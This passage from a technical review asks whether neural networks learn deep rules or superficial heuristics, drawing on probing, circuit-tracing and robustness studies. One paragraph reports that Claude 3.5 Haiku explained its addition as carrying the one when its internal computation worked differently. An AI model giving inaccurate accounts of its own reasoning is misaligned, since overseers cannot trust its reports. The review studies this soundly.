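- **The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.** Otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same decision.
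- **The agent copes with every local intervention.** A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the values of the others. The agent must do well after any such change to any variable, including hidden ones, and after random mixtures of changes.
- **The agent knows which change has occurred.** This makes its task easier. An agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.
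- **The environment is not a rare exception.** In a few finely balanced environments, a variable has no effect on the average score, so the agent's decisions reveal nothing about it.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's design or training, so the theorem applies equally to a neural network, a symbolic program and a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The agent doesn't have to store its knowledge as anything like a diagram of causes. A table of correct decisions would satisfy the theorem, as long as it covered every intervention.

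A network can do very well on familiar data without meeting the theorem's conditions, so Marcus's opponents cannot use the theorem to argue from ordinary test scores that a network has learned a causal model. If a network did meet the conditions, Marcus could not say that it had learned only correlations, because correlations alone would not be enough to meet them. Nobody has shown that a large trained network meets them in a realistic environment. Richens and Everitt add that training cannot produce a causal model if the data do not determine one. For example, we usually cannot tell from records of how often two things occur together which one causes the other.

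*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents that act on their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes that paper's assumptions. Agents may act partly at random and need only a low average regret, rather than a low regret on every goal. In the proof, an agent bets on whether an action will have a certain effect at most k times in n attempts, or more often. If it bets well on average, an observer can estimate the probability of the effect from its bets. With an average regret of 2%, the average error of these estimates is at most roughly 0.2 for goals of 100 attempts and 0.05 for goals of 10,000. Pursuing goals only one step ahead does not require an accurate model.

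He also proves a version for agents that see only part of their environment. These agents must remember enough to tell apart the situations that matter to their bets. But he points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The usual levels of CoinRun, for example, never tested whether an agent distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

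### From pattern recognition to step-by-step reasoning

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) places pattern recognition and reasoning on one spectrum, whereas Marcus treats them as different in kind. The paper argues that the training text determines where a language model falls on this spectrum. If a few recent tokens are enough to determine what may come next, the model can learn to reason in steps. If the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, the model has to recognise patterns across that whole stretch.

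A complete chain of thought can be represented as a path through a de Bruijn graph, from a starting node to an answer. Each node is a run of c tokens, and each edge adds a token at the end and drops one from the beginning. If c is 4 and the only tokens are 0 and 1, writing a 1 after 0110 leads to 1101. Since many paths share edges, a model that has learned the edges can combine them into chains it has never seen.

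Suppose that the training examples are complete paths, drawn at random from a graph without loops, and that every path is equally likely. A path counts as covered once each of its edges has appeared in some example, even if the path itself has not. Let |E| be the number of edges, and let ε be the share of paths that may remain uncovered. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of examples needed is at most

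|E| / ε

This is because the edges that take longest to appear affect the fewest paths. An edge on a share q of the paths takes 1/q examples to appear, on average, and until then it leaves at most a share q of the paths uncovered. The two factors cancel, so each edge contributes the same amount to the bound however rare it is.

A graph with eleven columns of ten nodes, in which every node has an edge to all ten nodes in the next column, has 1,000 edges but 100 billion paths. When ε is 0.05, covering 95% of the paths takes at most 20,000 examples on average, or one example for every five million paths. About 500 would be enough in a graph this regular.

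The bound gives the number of examples needed to contain the necessary pieces of the paths, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn those pieces or join them correctly. Nadgir and colleagues tested whether transformers do this by training them on artificial graphs. The number of examples the transformers needed did grow in proportion to the number of edges. In some cases, they learned over 95% of the paths after seeing only one in 100 billion of them. They also learned paths longer than any in their training.

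This is good evidence that networks with ordinary training can produce new combinations, which the networks tested on SCAN often failed to do. But an edge that never appears in training is no easier to learn than before. The researchers also disguised some paths by swapping tokens according to their position, without changing the underlying structure. The transformers then needed about as many examples as they would for a much larger graph. They had learned the visible transitions between tokens instead of the simpler structure underneath, much as Marcus would expect.

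### Accurate chains of thought can be fragile

Nadgir and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, so each step depended only on recent text. It got 97.3% of answers right. A version that listed the operations without the equations got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a version that gave only the answer. But the best version's accuracy fell considerably on problems longer than any in its training.

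The researchers also replaced some of the models' operations with random ones, such as adding 5 to both sides. This does not change the solution, so a careful solver would carry on from the new equation. With a 30% chance of replacement at each step, the version that wrote out every equation got 190 answers right, while the version that wrote none got 428. The first version relied on its latest equation, so it tended to carry forward any mistake it made there. The second version often reached the right answer after incorrect steps, which suggests that it was not really using them.

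A model with a more superficial method can therefore score better on a perturbation test, because damage to its working has no effect if the model doesn't use that working. The researchers recommend stating the current equation at moderate intervals as a compromise.

The extra length of the better chains does not explain their advantage. In a second task, the model had to track where characters in a story believed objects were. Writing out everyone's beliefs after each event gave 86.6% accuracy, while retelling the events at a similar length, without the beliefs, gave 43.8%. But in the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, irrelevant text helped small networks, so the value of meaningful steps seems to depend on the model or the task.

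Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models also reason from recent text by limiting the text available to Qwen3-14B. With only the question and its last 70 tokens, the model kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, although its correct solutions normally ran to about a thousand tokens. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, it needed the last 900 tokens to keep 75% of its accuracy. School arithmetic suits this approach because each step produces a short result that the next can use. Nadgir and colleagues accept that many other tasks probably cannot be broken down like this.

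## What is found inside trained networks

Two networks can give the same answers by different means. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small networks that draw a picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position. People had bred some of these networks on a website called Picbreeder, where visitors picked the pictures they liked and the site produced random variations of the networks behind them. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. One picture was a skull, which both kinds of network drew in practically the same way. Changing one weight in the bred network opened the skull's mouth and changing another closed an eye, while changing the trained network's weights tended to distort the whole picture.

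Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It stores information that should be in one place, such as the skull's symmetry, in several places, and it mixes together things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same fault, but they have not shown it. The comparison also favours the bred network, which descended from a long line of networks that produced other pictures people had chosen. The trained network was fitted to a single picture of a skull, so its training did not require it to learn how a mouth moves.

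Comparing answers reveals such a difference only if the test happens to change the right condition. Researchers can also look for it directly, because they can record and alter every number inside a network.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Each input produces a pattern of activity in a network's units. Researchers test whether this activity contains a certain piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the information from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains the information. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers usually train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

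A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Some of KataGo's channels responded differently to closed and broken rings of stones, yet the program still misjudged the rings. To show that a network uses the information, researchers need to change the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. If a network treats a white disc as black after researchers alter the activity that seems to represent the disc's colour, that activity was guiding the network's behaviour.

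### A board inside an Othello program

In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Nobody can tell which moves are legal without knowing the colours of the discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

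The researchers then trained a probe to report whether each square was black, white or empty. In the best layer it was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% in the same layer of an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe would report a different state for one square:

new x = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activity, L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent applied to the activity instead of the weights. After several steps, the model continued its calculation and predicted the next move.

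The model's predictions now matched the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered boards could never occur in a legal game, and the average was only 0.06. The model therefore applied its rules to boards that no training game could have contained, which counts against the view that networks fail as soon as inputs differ from their training examples. However, each altered board differed from a normal one by only one square, so most of the smaller patterns on it were still familiar from training.

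Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, and these were wrong more than 20% of the time. They concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler explanation, which is that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe trained to detect that distinction can read the board. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such a probe works even on a model with one layer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that a simple linear change to the activity is enough to alter the predicted moves. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white, the distinction a person would use, so a failed probe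 is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

The model's board is accurate, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a later analysis, concluded that the model calculates it using many separate rules of thumb.

Pretrained language models can also learn a rule that is separate from particular words. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 to translate between artificial languages. They then trained it on a second task with the same grammar but different words, using examples too limited to teach the whole grammar. T5 scored 72% on the second task when it had trained on the first, and 19% when it had not. When the first task kept its words but used a different grammar, the score was 16%, so translation practice in general did not explain the gain. The researchers traced the learned grammar to a few attention heads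 (parts of the network that pass information between words) in T5's middle layers.

### From Dallas to Austin

Othello-GPT learned one small game, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A model might instead link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" because the words often occur together.

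A single unit in a large model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from millions of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They then traced how the features affected one another. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these features raised the probability of "Austin".

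To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with the activity for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model's answer became "Sacramento", although the sentence still mentioned Dallas. With the activity for Georgia, the answer became "Atlanta". The model was evidently using the state as an intermediate step that could be combined with other facts. But the tracing also revealed a weaker shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, which the model used at the same time as the two-step inference.

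The substitute only approximates the original model and leaves part of its activity unexplained. The activity swaps are stronger evidence because the researchers made them in the original model. The experiment shows that the model can join two facts internally, but the example involves a famous city in a famous state, and only behavioural tests on many such questions can show how often the model succeeds.

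### Adding with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of four openly available language models, including Llama3-8B, as they solved arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much this shifted the answer. A small set of components accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers kept that set and fixed everything else at its average activity, Llama3-8B retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer.

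They examined the 3,200 most important units in this set for each operation and could match 91% of them to simple patterns. One unit became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other units responded to features such as an even first number, and no unit calculated the answer alone.

Such rules can pick out a single number by overlapping. Suppose one unit boosts answers from 150 to 180 and another boosts answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and a unit for a narrower range can then single out one of them. With enough reliable rules, this would work as well as the method people learn at school.

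Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the rules mattered by switching off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. They also found that the sums the model got wrong matched slightly more rules than the sums it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer less support. They had expected to find too few matching rules for the sums it got wrong.

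This is the clearest evidence that a language model can succeed at a task with a general solution by combining many narrow rules. It fits Marcus's description well, but Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves, and another observer might find a more unified pattern in the same units. The models also receive a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily work column by column. The researchers accept that a model given separate digits might behave differently. Some small networks trained only on arithmetic have learned real algorithms, including for addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2.

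Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. When the model was asked how it had reached 95, its explanation was the standard method of carrying the one. Like the exchanged maze searches, this result is a reason not to treat what a model writes as a record of what it calculated.

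### A street map with impossible streets

A network might also learn a set of narrow rules that usually work well together but don't form a consistent whole. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such inconsistencies in models that give directions in Manhattan. Each training example named a starting point and a destination, then listed turns such as "east" and "north". One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, and a third on random walks through the city. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places that it had not seen together in training.

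When two routes reach the same intersection and have the same final destination, the same directions should be possible from there. Vafa and colleagues checked whether each model treated such routes alike, and also forced it to take random but legal detours. The figures below are percentages.

| Training routes | Probe reads current intersection | Treats same place alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns changed |
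|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92 | 5 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The first two rows show why a successful probe is not enough. Probes could usually recover the driver's location from the models' internal activity, but the models could not navigate after a few unexpected turns.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets that had impossible orientations and crossed over others. To check whether a few random mistakes could produce such a map, they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those directions looked much more like Manhattan.

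The test of whether a model treats the same place consistently is very strict, because a single disagreement in up to 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The random-walk model passed every time when the test covered only the next turn. It also completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were random detours, so a model can be useful even if its map is incoherent by this standard.

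Training data made a large difference in Othello too. The Othello-GPT trained on random games treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike 98% of the time. A version trained on championship games scored 0%, and almost never finished a legal game when a tenth of its moves were random. Champions avoid most legal moves, and shortest routes leave out most ways of reaching a street, so the training data for these models covered little of the game or the city. The amount of data also differed, with about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones. But amount alone doesn't explain the result in Manhattan, where the model trained with varied street lengths had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did no better.

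### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also explains much besides orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

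They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had already learned about forces, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Symbolic regression found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Symbolic regression found the correct law every time when it was applied to predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

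That comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test orbit in the further training. In a separate test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the network still did badly.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. A linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A network that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends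 on it.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how far back it could look. By Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one over a short interval Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A planet's acceleration depends only on its current position and the mass of the sun. A network that sees only the recent past has to work out something like this relationship, while one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues report that long histories led to Kepler's solution and short ones to an internal representation of Newton's forces.

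The result shows that gradient descent can find the deeper law without anyone writing it into the network. But the researchers already knew the law when they chose these settings, and someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not know how much history to withhold from the network. Kepler's ellipse is also far from superficial, since it holds for planets outside the training data and fails to carry over only when the task changes from predicting positions to predicting forces.

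Large language models may not apply Newton's law of gravitation even though it appears many times in their training data. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other 440 moments were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

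### How much is rule and how much is heuristic

The evidence suggests that superficial and deep processing can occur in the same network. Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a two-step inference and a direct association to answer the same question. Othello-GPT tracked the board accurately by combining many rules of thumb. Whether a network's knowledge is deep enough also depends on what the network is used for.

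In later work on Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the game and then on new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to give the same answer for two different boards if both allowed the same next moves. Their original training had rewarded them only for distinguishing boards by those moves. But they had also kept other information about the board. On the task of saying which colour had more discs, a transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

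Nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviour comes from each kind of rule. The 96% figure for Llama3-8B covers only sums with numbers up to 1,000 that the model answered correctly. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were mostly short. Researchers also tend to publish the cases they can explain, which may be the ones where a model's method is unusually tidy.

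## Whether scale or new methods remove the failures

Most of the networks whose inner workings researchers have examined are small or several years old. Developers have since trained much larger models on much broader data and changed how models learn and what software surrounds them. If superficial learning is a general limitation of deep learning, the failures should persist in some form despite these changes.

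### The case for scale

A photograph of a cow on a beach is no longer out-of-distribution once the training data includes enough holiday photographs. Broad data also weakens shortcuts, because a coincidence that holds in one place often fails in another. This is probably part of why robots trained in more homes did better in new ones.

Once a language model has learned the common phrases, much of its remaining error comes from not knowing enough about the situations that texts describe. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A model can rule out "grapes" from word statistics alone, but knowing who gives grades and why helps it choose well between "deserved" and "intended". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is therefore "learning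 a world model", which includes people's hopes and motivations.

Marcus and Chollet can accept all this and still reply that broad data only widens the range of familiar inputs, and that performance falls just as steeply outside it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning objected on different grounds in 2022, arguing that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. They were criticizing text as a source of knowledge, not neural networks.

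An ordinary test can't distinguish networks that generalise better from networks that were just trained on more data, because both would score higher. Image recognition researchers have a measure that comes closer to doing so.

### Effective robustness

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. ImageNetV2 is a new set of test photographs that researchers gathered by following the original procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on both, but most networks trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on the new set.

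A network that scores higher on ImageNet usually scores higher on ImageNetV2 too, so a high score on the new photographs may only mean that the network is better at recognising images in general. Effective robustness corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy under changed conditions − β(accuracy under ordinary conditions)

Here β is a curve, fitted to a group of baseline models, that predicts a model's accuracy under changed conditions from its ordinary accuracy.

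Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet. β predicts that it will lose the usual 12 points on ImageNetV2 and score 63%. If it scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. A person who scored 75% on both sets would have an effective robustness of 12 points. Suppose a second model scores 80% on ImageNet, for which β predicts 69% on ImageNetV2. If it scores exactly 69%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it does as well on ImageNetV2 as the first model.

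Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that for many pairs of tests, β is remarkably regular. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under changed conditions against its ordinary accuracy. The points fell close to a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(changed accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The constants a and b depend on the pair of tests. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from different years and regions.

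Increasing the training data from 1% to 80% of one dataset improved both scores but did not make models more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicted, as Marcus and Chollet would expect. But older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours showed the same relationship between the two scores as deep networks on the tests where Miller and colleagues compared them, so the loss of accuracy was not specific to deep learning.

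The linear relationship between accuracy under ordinary and changed conditions does not always hold. Models that scored 95% on tissue images under ordinary conditions scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under changed conditions. Shortcuts can also reverse it.

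### Why CLIP was different

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, was one of the first models to rise well above the line on several tests at once. It learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for other pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category and picks the best match. Its accuracy dropped only about 6 points on ImageNetV2.

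CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that it was unclear which difference explained its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of language during training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive objective for matching images with texts. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data by showing that training on random subsets did not change effective robustness.

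To test the role of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with category labels. The captions brought no clear gain in effective robustness. They also took a more varied collection of about 15 million photographs and replaced its captions with category labels, which they assigned by searching the captions for category names. A model trained on these labels, without a language model, matched the accuracy of CLIP's method. Only the variety of the training images produced large gains in effective robustness. Language helped indirectly, because captions from the web let developers use varied images that nobody had labelled.

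So training on data other than ImageNet substantially changed how the network generalised. However, the web contains many drawings and oddly angled photographs, so CLIP may recognise a sketch of a guitar because it has often seen that kind of picture. In that case, CLIP is familiar with more kinds of picture but not necessarily better at handling unfamiliar ones. Models trained on ImageNet also have an advantage on ImageNet's own test, because they trained on exactly that kind of photograph and CLIP did not. CLIP's accuracy may fall less on the other tests partly because it lacks that advantage on the first.

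Vision models have continued to improve. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that models trained on huge numbers of social media images set records on ImageNet-Sketch and on ObjectNet, a test with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. A record score does not necessarily mean greater effective robustness, because models that do better on standard images usually do better on these tests too. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites recent evidence that models combining images and language can still be fragile when images are distorted.

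### Planted errors in small and large language models

The effects of size and data are harder to separate in language models, because larger models usually train on more text and receive more training afterwards. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared 13 models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. Each model had to complete a school arithmetic solution after being given the first part, which sometimes contained a deliberate change.

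In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and receives 42 more. The altered solution gives 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and gave the wrong answer. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, corrected it and got the right answer. Another kind of change switched units halfway through, such as by giving a result in seconds when the problem used minutes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from seven of the models, first with the original partial solution and then with the altered one.

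| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 → 96 | 100 → 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to the share of its accuracy that each model kept:

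share kept = c + s × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The slope s is the gain from making a model ten times larger. It was 0.194 for arithmetic errors and 0.065 for changed units. Irrelevant extra steps hardly hurt models of any size, so the slope for them was close to zero.

The researchers conclude that scale greatly reduces the harm from arithmetic errors, but that changed units remain a challenge for models of every size. The first conclusion is well supported, even though they had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The second is less secure, because the slope for changed units is shallow partly because they hurt most small models less than arithmetic errors did. Each score also comes from only 100 problems, and the researchers mark the losses from changed units as statistically significant for only two models, Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini.

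Some of the unit errors are not really reasoning errors. When asked how many minutes a window cleaner needs, GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 seconds, which is the correct length of time in the wrong unit. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the other questions don't specify a unit.

Continuing from someone else's wrong sum is also not clear evidence of a superficial rule. A person who trusts the supplied working could make the same mistake, and the study tested no people. The larger models are evidently better at checking, but the study doesn't show whether this is because of their size or their training, since it didn't compare models of the same size with different training.

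### Reinforcement learning against imitation

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and a program scores the answers to determine its reward. Reinforcement learning might produce a more general rule because it doesn't tie the model to the wording of particular solutions.

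*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always explained the rule in force. Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used equal computing power. The table shows accuracy (%) under the changed conditions.

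| Task and change | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, other colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

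Imitation made the model worse in every row, while reinforcement learning improved it. But with new card values, the model trained by reinforcement learning still solved only about one hand in seven. Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first, because the original model's answers were too rambling for the scoring program to reward. It also could not repair a model that had already had too much imitation training.

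Lin, Sang and colleagues traced the collapse to the training data in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025). The instructions had always given the same card values, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt without making mistakes. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. They told a trained model to answer with numbers instead of words such as "up", but set the scoring program to accept only the original words. The model succeeded about as often as before, so it was evidently ignoring the new instruction.

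When Lin and colleagues used random words for the four directions in each training example, models trained by imitation did much better under new instructions. The prompt now contained information that the model needed, as in the meta-learning experiments where the meanings of words kept changing. Varied instructions did not prepare models for harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, but demonstrations with written reasoning helped a lot with those. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

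Two later studies used less artificial tasks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate 20,480 long solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, performance in other subjects had hardly improved and in some cases had fallen. After eight passes, Qwen3-14B's score had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on a programming test. Researchers who stop training during an early dip could therefore wrongly conclude that the limit is permanent.

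When Ren and colleagues also trained the model on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, its science score still rose to 53%. The game contains no science, so the model must have picked up something more general, perhaps the habit of checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models trained on the same examples mostly learned to write at greater length. This supports the case for scale, because the weaker models copied only the outward form of a procedure that the stronger model learned to use. Parameter count alone does not explain the difference, since the larger but older InternLM2.5-20B gained much less from the game. Models trained on long reasoning also became more likely to answer harmful requests.

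Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons of imitation with reinforcement learning usually give imitation less data. Their reinforcement learning run generated eight solutions to each problem, while imitation normally receives one. When they gave imitation the same number of solutions, about 138,000, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside mathematics. Roughly 98,000 of these solutions had wrong answers, yet including them helped, possibly because many of their steps were right. The larger sets also contained more examples of rare methods, which the trained models then used more often on other subjects.

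Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap between the two methods in vision-language models by filtering the training data, and the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that imitation's poor results may come from unfavourable training conditions. This work weakens the claim that imitation always produces superficial rules. But Lin and colleagues took the reasoning in their demonstrations from a model already trained on the task by reinforcement learning, and 90% of the solutions in Hou and colleagues' most successful mixture also came from such a model. These experiments show that imitation can pass on a good procedure, but not that a model can discover one through imitation.

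### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 90% without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't already solve with repeated attempts.

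*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. It reports that the original models could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained ones, and that training sometimes removed a correct one. If so, reinforcement learning makes models more reliable without giving them deeper rules, which psychologists would call a gain in performance rather than competence.

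*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a way around this limit. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. It raised the single-attempt score and pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The limit reported in 2025 is therefore not inherent to reinforcement learning, although some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

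### Adapting during the test

The experiments that Marcus described in 2018 tested networks whose weights were fixed after training. A system can also adapt to a problem while working on it. The simplest way is for the model to use examples or feedback in its input, which leaves the weights unchanged. Test-time training adjusts the weights for each problem.

Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply the same change to a fourth grid. The program can hide one of the three pairs and train the network to predict it from the other two. It can make more practice puzzles by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. After brief training, the network attempts the real question, and the program then restores the original weights.

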